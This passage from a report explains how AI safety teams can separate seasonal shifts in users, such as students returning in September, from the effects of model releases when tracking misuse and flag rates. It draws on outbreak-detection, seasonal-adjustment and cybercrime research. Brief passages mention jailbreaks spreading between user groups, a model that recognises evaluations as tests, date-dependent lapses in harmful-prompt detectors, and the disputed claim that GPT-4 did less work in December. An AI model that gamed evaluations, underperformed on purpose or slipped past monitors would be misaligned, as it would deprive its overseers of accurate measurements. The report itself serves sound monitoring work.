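and officials investigate any disease that scores 1 or more. With an expected count of 20, a limit of 35 and 41 actual cases, the score is 21/15, or 1.4.

The method also gives less weight to unusually high counts from the past. Otherwise, an outbreak last March would raise the limit for this March and could hide a new one. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that the original version raised too many false alarms, mainly because it down-weighted high counts too much and used too few weeks. Their revision, published in full in 2013, uses all the weeks from the five years, divides the year into ten seasonal levels, always includes a trend and down-weights only more extreme counts.

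Such methods are hard to test on real data because nobody knows exactly when every outbreak began. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) split each disease's real counts into a baseline and apparent outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added the two back together. Across 959 diseases, the original method wrongly flagged 1.63% of weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. Two revised versions wrongly flagged 0.76% and 0.87% of weeks and detected 51% and 53% of outbreaks. At those rates, a safety team tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour would get a false alarm about every three weeks from the original method and about every six weeks from the revised ones.

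Serfling's method counts deaths from ordinary winter flu as excess because its baseline leaves flu out, while Farrington's method doesn't flag them because it compares each winter with earlier winters. If conversations about self-harm rose in every exam season, a baseline fitted outside exam seasons would make the whole rise count as excess, but a comparison with earlier exam seasons would show nothing unusual.

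### Mondays and public holidays

Daily data also have a weekly cycle, which holidays interrupt. In syndromic surveillance, English health officials track how many people see a family doctor with symptoms such as severe asthma, because this is faster than waiting for laboratory results. Few surgeries open at weekends or on public holidays, and the first day back is busy. Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting for day of the week and public holiday effects*, gave each day a scaling factor relative to an average working day. For severe asthma, the factor was 1.30 on Mondays, 0.87 on Thursdays and 0.01 on public holidays. They gave the first working day after a holiday the same factor as a Monday.

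The usual remedy, a seven-day moving average, removes the weekly cycle but creates false trends around holidays. Buckingham-Jeffery and colleagues constructed an artificial series with a constant level of illness, 2,900 consultations in every normal week, and one Monday holiday. While the seven days include the holiday, the average is 16–22% too low. When the holiday drops out, the seven days include both the busy Tuesday after it and the following Monday, so the average jumps by 26% overnight, to 6% above normal.

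Their correction divides the seven-day total by the sum of the seven scaling factors. In the made-up series, a normal week has 2,900 consultations and its factors add up to 5, which gives 580 consultations per working day. The holiday week has 2,436 consultations and its factors add up to 4.2, which also gives 580.

The mix of people using a chatbot on a public holiday probably resembles a Sunday's. With the invented misuse rates from earlier, the weekend mix adds 1.4 flags per 10,000 conversations. A week with a Monday holiday has three days with that mix instead of two, so if traffic were the same every day, its misuse rate would be about 0.2 flags per 10,000 conversations higher than usual.

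### A count model for safety data

An analyst can combine these corrections in one regression for the daily number of flagged conversations:

log(expected flags) = log(conversations) + trend + weekday + school term + holiday + yearly cycle + release.

The formula leaves out a constant that sets the overall level. Because the left side is a logarithm, effects that add in the formula multiply in the rate itself. In the September example, the misuse rate rose from 40 to 52 per 100,000 conversations, a factor of 1.3, whose natural logarithm is 0.26. If the estimated effects were 0.15 for the school term and 0.11 for the release, the return to school would have raised the rate by 16% and the release by 12%, which together give the factor of 1.3 (1.16 × 1.12).

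The *log(conversations)* term turns a count into a rate, since twice as many conversations should produce twice as many flags. This assumes that the extra conversations resemble the existing ones, which is often wrong when schools reopen. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in England's Covid alerts for 316 local areas. The model originally adjusted the number of positive tests for the total number of tests. In March 2021, secondary school pupils began regular testing as schools reopened, and the surge in tests lowered the share that were positive. About a week later, testing declined, the share rose again and the system rated more areas red. Simms and colleagues then removed the adjustment and modelled the number of cases alone.

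Homework could have the same effect on a misuse rate, by adding many harmless conversations in September and removing them in June. A team can check for this by plotting flags and conversations separately. But it can't stop dividing flags by conversations if the number of users is growing quickly, because flags would rise with growth alone.

The *trend* term follows gradual change. The *weekday* term gives each day of the week its own level and is unnecessary with weekly totals. The *school term* variable is 1 when schools are in session and 0 during school holidays. For a worldwide service, it could be the share of users who live where schools are open. The *holiday* term covers public holidays and the days just after them.

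The *yearly cycle* is Serfling's pair of waves, which can account for anything else that changes smoothly through the year. A smooth wave fits the first day of term badly, so the model also needs the school variable. But both the waves and the school variable change in summer, so the model may not reliably divide the seasonal effect between them.

The *release* indicator is 0 before the new model arrives and 1 afterwards. If the company moves users over gradually, the indicator is instead the share of traffic on the new model. Its coefficient estimates how much the rate jumped at the release. Any change to the grader or the filters needs its own indicator.

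Flag counts usually vary more than they would if flags occurred independently. With independent flags, a week with 100 expected flags would usually have between 80 and 120. But a popular jailbreak prompt can produce dozens of flags in a few days. If this makes the variance four times as large, the range becomes roughly 60 to 140, and a week with 130 flags is no longer surprising. Farrington's method estimates this multiplier from past data and scales the variance by it. Some analysts instead use a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance grows faster than the mean.

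Neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar, because a prompt that is popular this week will probably still be around next week. *Excess Mortality Associated with Influenza Epidemics in Portugal, 1980 to 2004* accounts for this kind of correlation with a seasonal ARIMA model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional week, 12 weeks provide about as much information on the average rate as four independent weeks. An analyst who ignores the correlation will be far too confident that a release changed the rate.

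### How official statistics remove the season

Economists have the same problem with retail sales, which rise every December. The simplest solution, which web analysts also use, is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier. As with the half-yearly counts of reports and bans, the result still includes everything else that changed during the year. The same month can also have a different number of weekend days from one year to the next, such as ten in November 2025 and nine in November 2026.

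Seasonal adjustment uses several years of data to estimate what is normal for each month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Seasonal Adjustment Questions and Answers* describes how the bureau splits a series into a trend, a seasonal part and an irregular remainder, and lists the start and end of the school year as one cause of seasonality. The bureau's program, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, first uses a regression to remove the effects of weekdays and moving holidays, then estimates the seasonal part. One of its two versions does this by repeated averaging. In simplified form, it divides each month's value by the trend and averages the results for each calendar month.

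Suppose a chatbot's misuse rate rises 30%, from 40 in August to 52 in September, and that the rate has averaged 0.90 times its trend in past Augusts and 1.12 times in past Septembers (invented figures). Dividing each month's rate by its seasonal average gives 40/0.90 = 44.4 for August and 52/1.12 = 46.4 for September, a rise of 4.5%.

Holidays that move, such as Ramadan and Easter, need separate treatment, because an average for March combines years with and without them. The program can estimate an Easter effect only if the data cover enough years in which Easter falls on different dates.

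STL, which Robert Cleveland and colleagues published in 1990, estimates the trend and the seasonal pattern by fitting smooth curves to nearby points. It lets the seasonal pattern change slowly and can limit the influence of outliers. It works with cycles of any length, so a team could use it to remove the weekly cycle from daily data, but it has no built-in correction for moving holidays. The averaging method in X-13 was made for monthly and quarterly figures, but *X11 decomposition*, from the documentation for the statistics program JDemetra+, describes a recent extension to weekly, daily and hourly data.

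Official statisticians usually have far more history than AI companies do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses ten years of data by default to seasonally adjust its state and local employment figures, and requires at least three years for a new series.

### Attacks for hire at Christmas

A rare example of a misuse series with seasonal terms comes from research on cybercrime. *Booters* are websites that, for a few dollars a month, flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many of their customers are teenagers who want to disconnect opponents from online games. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, tested whether police action reduced these attacks, using weekly counts from decoy computers that attackers mistake for ones they can exploit.

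Collier and colleagues' negative binomial model covers June 2016 to April 2019. It includes a trend, 11 terms for the months (January is the reference), one for Easter, and an indicator for each of five police actions, court actions or similar events. The trend was about 1% a week, or 68% a year. The monthly effects were small by comparison, ranging from 13% below January (in June) to 10% above it (in December). They say that attacks are strongly linked to school holidays, but their estimated Easter effect was close to zero.

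In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks (95% interval 27% to 37%). Another team, which used data only from October 2018 to January 2019, found a smaller drop. Collier and colleagues suggest this may be because four months of data can't account for seasonal changes. If attacks would normally have risen over Christmas, comparing them with their autumn level would understate the effect.

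The estimate is less secure than its narrow interval suggests. Collier and colleagues added an indicator wherever attacks fell well below the model's prediction and then matched these periods to events, which makes it easier to find an event for every drop. Their indicators also cover all three Christmases in the data. They matched the 2016 period to the aftermath of a hacking forum's ban on booter adverts, the 2017 period to the sentencing of a 19-year-old in the UK for offences linked to a booter called vDOS, and the 2018 period to the FBI action. The model therefore has no undisturbed Christmas for comparison, although it has some ordinary weeks from January and February.

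A later study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), had the same difficulty with a larger takedown, in which police seized 49 booter addresses on 14 December 2022. It used two years of data from four sources, with terms for each month and a separate indicator for the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. The table converts the study's coefficients into percentages. For the first three sources, it covers only the type of attack that booters commonly use.

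| Source of attack counts | Christmas 2021, no takedown | December 2022, takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy computers) | −37% | −39% |
| AmpPot (decoy computers) | +24%, not significant | −43% |
| Netscout (security company) | −18% | −16% |
| Booters' own counters | −9%, not significant | −13% |

Attacks fell by a statistically significant amount in all four sources in 2022, and Vu and colleagues conclude that the takedown probably contributed. But in three of them, attacks had fallen by about as much the year before, without a takedown. Vu and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because attacks often decline around Christmas. A December model based on the 2016–2019 data, in which December was the highest month, would have predicted a rise.

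Collier and colleagues' evidence on advertising is more convincing because it doesn't depend on estimating the season. From late December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search adverts warning young people in the UK that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets kept rising. The two countries have similar school and Christmas holidays, so the season is unlikely to explain the difference.

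### Too few Septembers

Twelve weeks of chatbot data contain 12 weekly cycles, which is enough for a rough estimate of the weekend effect. They don't contain a complete yearly cycle, and a model may not stay in use for a full year. Williams and colleagues' sample for GPT-5.1 covers only four weeks.

In the September example, the difficulty is worse than a lack of precision. Until the end of August, the school term and release indicators are both 0, and from then on they are both 1 (ignoring a day or two). If *s* is the effect of the term and *r* the effect of the release, the regression contains

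*s* × term + *r* × release = (*s* + *r*) × term,

so it can estimate only the sum, 0.26. More conversations from the same autumn would give a more precise sum but wouldn't help to divide it.

The Christmas holidays can help separate the students' effect from the new model's, because the students leave while the model remains in use. If the rate returned to 40, that would suggest that the students caused the change. But Christmas also changes other kinds of use, and the company may have released another model by then, as OpenAI did in December 2025.

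Earlier Septembers help only if there are enough of them. Suppose the misuse rate rose by 10%, 20% and 30% in three Septembers without a release. The average is 20%, but three years are too few to estimate reliably how much the rise varies, so a 95% prediction interval for the next September runs from about −30% to +70%. Ten Septembers with the same average and spread would narrow it to between −4% and +44%, which would still include the 30% rise in the example. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, has had only four Septembers, and its models and users changed greatly between them. A randomised comparison of the old and new models would avoid the problem, because both would face the same September.

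Another option is to leave out the yearly cycle, as Simms and colleagues did for Covid, which had no earlier years to compare with. They predicted each area's cases from a 42-day baseline, using only a trend and the day of the week. In areas that averaged 216 cases a day, their predictions were typically off by about 40 cases a day one day ahead and 103 two weeks ahead. A chatbot company could start such a system within two months of launch, but it would probably raise an alarm every September, and someone would have to work out whether returning students had caused it.

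### When a season looks like a signal

An indicator can seem to predict a problem only because both follow the same seasonal pattern. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's searches. Its engineers tested 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that best matched doctors' reports of flu-like illness between 2003 and 2007. That period contains only four winters, and many things become more common in winter. The engineers had to discard searches about high school basketball, which closely followed the flu season.

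Google's estimates matched the doctors' reports very well in the period used to build the system, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found that R² fell to 0.64 over the following two and a half years. They also used Serfling baselines to measure the excess illness in both series when a new flu virus began to spread outside the normal season in spring 2009. Google's estimates missed almost the entire first wave, showing only 3% of the excess in the doctors' reports.

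*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by staff at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes the pandemic as the first chance to test the system in a non-seasonal outbreak. Google rebuilt the system that autumn with data from the pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version overestimated the excess by a factor of 2.7. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance. A shared season can't explain this second failure. News coverage and changes in how people search are more likely causes.

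A safety team might use the share of conversations that mention exams as an indicator of misuse because the two have risen and fallen together for two school years. But the indicator might not rise if a new jailbreak increased misuse in July. The team can test the indicator by subtracting the usual seasonal pattern from both series and seeing whether the remaining changes still match. The test is weak with only two years of data, which is too little to estimate the seasonal pattern well.

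### What an adjustment can hide

Seasonal adjustment can also hide recurring harm that needs attention. Suppose a model gives unsafe help with self-harm in 8 of every 100,000 responses each May, during exams, and in 5 the rest of the year (invented rates). After adjustment, the series is almost flat. It correctly shows that this May is no worse than the last one, but it hides that the rate is 60% higher every May than in other months. A company that publishes an adjusted series should therefore also publish the seasonal pattern it removed.

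Serfling's approach keeps recurring harm visible only if the analyst can find a part of the year without that harm. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends* warns that the estimated number of flu deaths depends on which months count as summer, and that the method can include unrelated deaths that follow the same seasonal pattern. Some estimates have been negative. Flu almost disappears in summer, but people try to misuse chatbots all year. A July baseline would therefore show how much more misuse there is in other months and miss the amount that is always there.

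Reducing false alarms can also delay detection. In Enki and colleagues' test, the revised methods raised about half as many false alarms, but when an outbreak lasted 11 weeks or more, they took over 2.4 weeks on average to detect it, compared with 1.3 for the original. For a safety team, an unnecessary investigation might take a few days, while a fault that goes undetected for another week could affect millions of conversations. The team could lower the alarm threshold in the weeks after a release, when a fault is more likely, and accept more false alarms.

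Waiting for an unusual count makes little sense for the most serious harms. Enki and colleagues note that a single case of certain dangerous diseases always requires investigation. A single case of a chatbot giving someone real help with a biological weapon should also prompt an investigation, whatever the time of year.

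## How can a monitor tell a change in the model from a change in its users?

To separate the effect of a new model from that of a new school term, a team needs traffic in which only one of them changed. It can leave some users on the old model, run old conversations through the new one, or look at places where term began at a different time.

### Leaving some users on the old model

A *holdback* is a random group of users who stay on the old model or safeguard while everyone else gets the new one. On 2 September, for example, the company could pick 5% of accounts at random, keep them on the old model for four weeks and grade both groups' conversations in the same way. Both groups would contain about the same share of students and cover the same weekends. If their rates differed by more than chance could explain, the model would have to be the cause. The holdback's rate is the old model's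 rate in September, which the team in the first example could not observe.

The lottery should assign people rather than conversations to a model, because otherwise a user could take a request that one model refused to the other. The comparison also works only if the two groups don't affect each other. If someone finds a jailbreak on the new model and posts it online, people still on the old model may try it too. Jailbreak attempts then rise on both models, and the comparison understates the effect of the release.

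The effect of a model change can still differ by season. Suppose a new model doubles the rate of flagged responses in coursework from an invented 4 per 10,000 to 8 and changes nothing else. With coursework at 19% of traffic during term, the overall rate rises by 0.76 per 10,000. In summer, with coursework at 8.6%, it rises by only 0.34. A holdback in July would therefore measure the July effect correctly but understate the October effect by more than half.

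Holdbacks are hardest to justify for safeguards. If a new safeguard cuts unsafe help with self-harm from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 responses, and the holdback receives 5 million responses a week, the experiment results in about 125 extra unsafe responses a week. Kireyev similarly points out that a company has to answer risky requests on purpose to test a refusal policy. Businesses that build on another company's model usually can't run this test, because they can't adjust how often the model refuses. If they switch to a different model, its abilities, style, speed and cost change too.

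A safer way to test a new filter is often to give it to everyone and run the old one silently alongside it, recording what the old one would have blocked. Both filters then process the same requests on the same day, and nobody loses protection. But the records can't show how users would have reacted to the old filter's decisions.

### Replaying two months through two models

A replay can fill in all four combinations of model and month. The numbers here are invented, and show flagged responses per 100,000.

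| | August's conversations | September's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 52 |
| New model | 51 | 60 |

Comparing the two rows within a column shows the effect of changing the model, because both models answer the same conversations. The effect of changing the conversations is the difference between the two columns within a row. In this example, the new model adds only 1 flag on August's conversations but 8 on September's, so it probably handles badly something that became more common in September, such as homework. A company that replayed only August's conversations before the release would have expected almost no change.

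The replays that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 cover three of the four combinations of model and conversation set. The missing combination is GPT-5.1 answering the conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. It would show whether the older model's rate would also have risen in December, or whether GPT-5.2 did especially badly on those conversations.

Replay assumes that users would have written the same messages to either model, which may be wrong, as with GPT-5.2 in December. Replaying only the first message of each conversation avoids some of this problem but misses anything that goes wrong later. Replay also can't explain a change in the misuse rate. Both models receive the same user messages, so a grader that looks only at those messages gives the same rate for both.

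Tools cause a different problem, because the world they act on has changed. If a user asked for the cheapest flight to Rome in August, a replay in September finds September's prices. Replaying a coding agent's work can be worse, since a model that edits files or sends network requests could do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues tried replacing the tools with a language model that invents their responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

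A second model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them; guessing would give 50%. That is encouraging, but the test used OpenAI employees' coding sessions, and customers' tools may be harder to imitate.

### Sending the same prompts on a schedule

A team can also send the model the same prompts every day. No users are involved, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the model, its hidden instructions, its filters or the computers that run it. The prompts should go through the same system that customers use, because a direct request to the model may skip the filters.

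A test can mislead a monitor if all its prompts have the same correct answer. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* recalls a 2023 study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over three months. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3% (Fortune, 2024). But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had gone from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so its default answer had changed, but it had not lost an ability. A safety test needs harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests alone.

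An unchanged model's performance may still vary over time. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They found no overall drift in its scores, but they did find daily and weekly rhythms, which they estimate account for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages. They suggest this happens because providers save computing power at busy times in ways that make answers worse. If so, the number of users alone could affect a model's behaviour.

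However, the rhythms may be mostly chance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten scores would have a variance of about 0.0068 even if GPT-4o's performance never changed. The published strengths of the six rhythms add up to 0.0014. If that is 20% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069, and real changes over time would explain almost none of it. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which repeated one prompt with GPT-4.1 over five days, found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable results.

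A model may also recognise the prompts as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests. A fixed sample of old user conversations would look more natural, but it would slowly go out of date.

### Did GPT-4 get lazier in winter?

The best-known claim about a seasonal change in a model dates from late 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had begun to give shorter answers and to explain tasks instead of doing them. According to the news site CIO Dive, OpenAI said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional. Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people work less in December, and was doing less work itself because its hidden instructions include the date.

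Rob Lynch, a product manager, sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two different dates and collected 477 answers for each. Answers with a December date were 5% shorter on average than those with a May date, with a p-value below 0.0000003. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the result on his blog.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths didn't follow a normal distribution, as Lynch's test assumed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he ran a different test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive also reported that other users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

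Arawjo's statistical objection isn't very strong by itself, because Lynch's test usually works on such data with hundreds of answers in each group. A bigger problem is that Lynch compared only two dates. If any change of date slightly alters the answers, May and December will differ even if the model has learned nothing about winter.

These tests are three years old and used a model OpenAI has long since replaced, but later research supports this explanation. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models every date in 2024 while keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics, though the best and worst of so many dates will be far apart even if most differ little. The dates that helped one model didn't help the others. On multiple-choice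 questions, two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, almost exactly what chance would give.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no consistent upward or downward trend over the year. A trend test alone could miss a winter slump, because January and December are at opposite ends of the calendar. But if all the models had shared such a slump, they would have done well and badly on the same dates.

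A model could also behave differently in winter even if its users stayed the same. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that January dates changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, five times as much as the median date did. They also tested detectors that read the model's internal activity to spot harmful prompts. With dates in mid-December and mid-January, the detectors missed 3.7–4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% at the date used to train them. A monitoring team could mistake the resulting drop in detections for a seasonal fall in misuse.

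Across six models, no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often the models refused safe requests. But when Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with one date and tried them with eight others, 68–85% still worked, depending on the date. The other dates aren't necessarily safer, because the prompts were chosen for having worked with the first date and some were likely to fail after any small change.

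One recommendation is to fix the date given to the model and record it. In a scheduled test, it would help to send each prompt twice, once with a fixed date and once with today's. If only the second set of answers changes, the date is responsible. A replayed conversation from August should keep its August date.

### Following the same users

A *panel* follows the same people before and after a release. The team compares the August and September flag rates of everyone who was active in August. Students who arrive in September can't affect the result, because they aren't in the panel.

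The method assumes that the people in the panel would have behaved the same in both months. But a student who used the chatbot all summer is in the panel, and her questions change when term starts. The team can reduce this problem by looking separately at people who rarely ask about coursework. It should also keep counting people who leave after the release, to avoid survivorship bias.

Panels also need many people when the events are rare. At 50 flags per 100,000 conversations, someone who has 40 conversations a month averages 0.02 flags a month. Nearly everyone has no flags in either month, so a few persistent people largely determine the result.

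A related design tests whether a trend bends suddenly on the day of a release. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applied it to the diversity of ideas in chat logs. It tested for bends when OpenAI switched GPT versions, then ran regressions for individual users. It found strong evidence of a bend at two of the switches and ambiguous evidence at another. Diversity fell steadily in GPT-4 conversations but showed no clear trend in GPT-3.5 conversations, perhaps partly because specialised work moved between the two models. A bend can reveal the effect of a release only if the user mix is changing smoothly at the time, so releases in the first week of September are particularly poorly suited to this design.

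### Comparing countries in term with countries on break

The earlier estimate that the winter break cut coursework's share of Claude.ai use by 7 points came from comparing countries. Between November and February, the share fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where they weren't. The estimate is the difference between these two declines, and it assumes that without the break the share would have fallen equally in both groups. This method is called *difference-in-differences*, and its assumption is called *parallel trends*.

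The assumption is doubtful here. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in lower-income countries, so the two groups may have started at different levels. Suppose the share was 28% in the countries on break and 15% in the others (invented figures that fit the published worldwide share of 19%). A fall of 5 points from 15% is a fall of one third. If coursework would have fallen by a third everywhere without the break, the countries on break would still have lost 9.3 points, and the break explains only 2.7 points of their fall.

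The Super Bowl adverts could have the opposite effect. They probably brought in mostly Americans, whose schools were in term. If these new users caused 2 of the 5 points in countries where schools were in term, and had no effect elsewhere, the school break explains 9 points rather than 7.

Anthropic could test the assumption with earlier data. Most students in both groups were probably in term between September and November, so coursework's share should have changed by about the same amount in both. If it fell by 4 percentage points in one group and 1 in the other, the two were already diverging before the break. Anthropic could also check the end of the break, when the share should rise, relative to the other countries, by about as much as the break had reduced it.

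The same design works for safety rates. Scottish schools return in mid-August and English ones in early September, so for about two weeks only Scottish pupils are back at school, and everyone still has the old model. If the flag rate rises in Scotland but not in England, the start of term is a likely cause. But if the usual rate is 50 flags per 100,000 conversations, distinguishing a 20% rise from chance would take nearly 900,000 graded conversations from each country before the Scottish return and as many again after it, and Scotland may not have that many.

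### Measures that a release should not affect

A *negative control* is something that the suspected cause can't have changed. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that older Americans who had received a flu vaccine were much less likely to die than those who hadn't, even before the flu season started, when the vaccine couldn't have helped them. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the vaccine's benefit.

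To separate a safeguard's effect from a seasonal change in users, a safety team can use a second measure that the season affects but the safeguard doesn't. Suppose a company introduces a filter for requests about illegal drugs on 1 September, and flags for drug requests rise by 20%. If flags for sexual content, which the filter doesn't cover, rise by 18%, a change in users probably explains most of both increases. Dividing 1.20 by 1.18 leaves a rise of about 2% in drug flags that the season doesn't explain. This assumes that the season affects both kinds of request in the same proportion, which the team can check against earlier Septembers.

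A new model can affect almost everything a monitor measures, so a good control for a whole release is harder to find. One option is the share of conversations whose first message attempts misuse, which the model has had less chance to influence.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to a different problem, estimating how well a prediction model is working before anyone knows the right answers, when both its users and the data about them may have changed. In one of their examples, a model predicts which customers will leave a music service. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave, but a software fault that records their listening as zero only makes them look inactive.

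The method starts with older data for which the right answers are known. It introduces the same fault into those data, then reweights them to match the current customers, using only characteristics the fault hasn't affected. In the music example with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 percentage points under the assumption that nothing had changed, 4.9 with ordinary reweighting and 3.0 with the combined method.

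A safety team could use this method to check its grader. For instance, if a fault in September deletes the ends of long conversations, the team can cut August's human-labelled conversations in the same way, reweight them by country and sign-up date, and measure how many mistakes the grader now makes. The method is promising but unproven for this purpose. Leest and colleagues tested it on tables of data with simulated faults, and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified each fault. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in a week when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Reweighting can't detect when similar people start to behave differently.

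### Diagnosing a 20% rise in September

Suppose a company releases a model on 2 September with a 5% holdback, and the rate of flagged responses rises from 50 per 100,000 in August to 60 in September. The table lists the checks the team should run, in order, with invented results.

| Check | Result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade August's stored responses again with the current grader | 50, as before | Near 60: the grader has changed |
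| 2. Count the flags and the accounts behind them | 1,000 and 1,200 flags, each from 2 million responses and many accounts | Few flags: possibly chance. Few accounts: perhaps one campaign |
| 3. Compare the holdback with everyone else in September | Old model 58, new model 60 | Old model near 50: the new model caused the rise |
| 4. Look at the scheduled prompts, with a fixed date | No change within either model | A jump on another day: someone changed the instructions, filters or servers |
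| 5. Replay both months through both models | Old model 50 and 58, new model 52 and 60 | New model worse only on September's conversations: a weakness in something users now ask for more often |
| 6. Compare groups of users, countries and first messages | Panel 52, everyone else 79; countries in term in both months rose from 50 to 52; misuse in first messages rose 16% | Panel and all countries near 60, first messages steady: look again for a fault in the model or measurement |

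The first two checks take little work, and the others are of little use if the grader has changed or the rise is just noise. With these counts, the 95% interval for the rise is about 10% to 31%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Repeated flags from the same people would widen the interval. The team should read the most serious cases without waiting for the other checks.

The team checks the holdback next because it needs the fewest assumptions. The rate rose by 8 on the old model, so most of the increase of 10 came from the time of year or the users. The new model appears to add the other 2, or about 3%. But if the team graded 2 million responses from each group, the 95% interval for the model's effect runs from a 5% fall to a 12% rise. The replay suggests a similar effect and gives the team specific pairs of responses to compare. It would be the best substitute if the company hadn't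 kept a holdback.

The last row helps to identify who is behind the increase. Established users account for little of it, and there was little change in countries whose schools were open in both months. Together with the rise in misuse in first messages, this makes returning students the most likely explanation, though other newcomers in the same countries could also produce this pattern.

This evidence doesn't justify withdrawing the model, but the team does have 20% more flagged responses per conversation to review. If the old model is safe enough, the team could also keep the holdback running until January to see whether the rate falls in both groups over Christmas.
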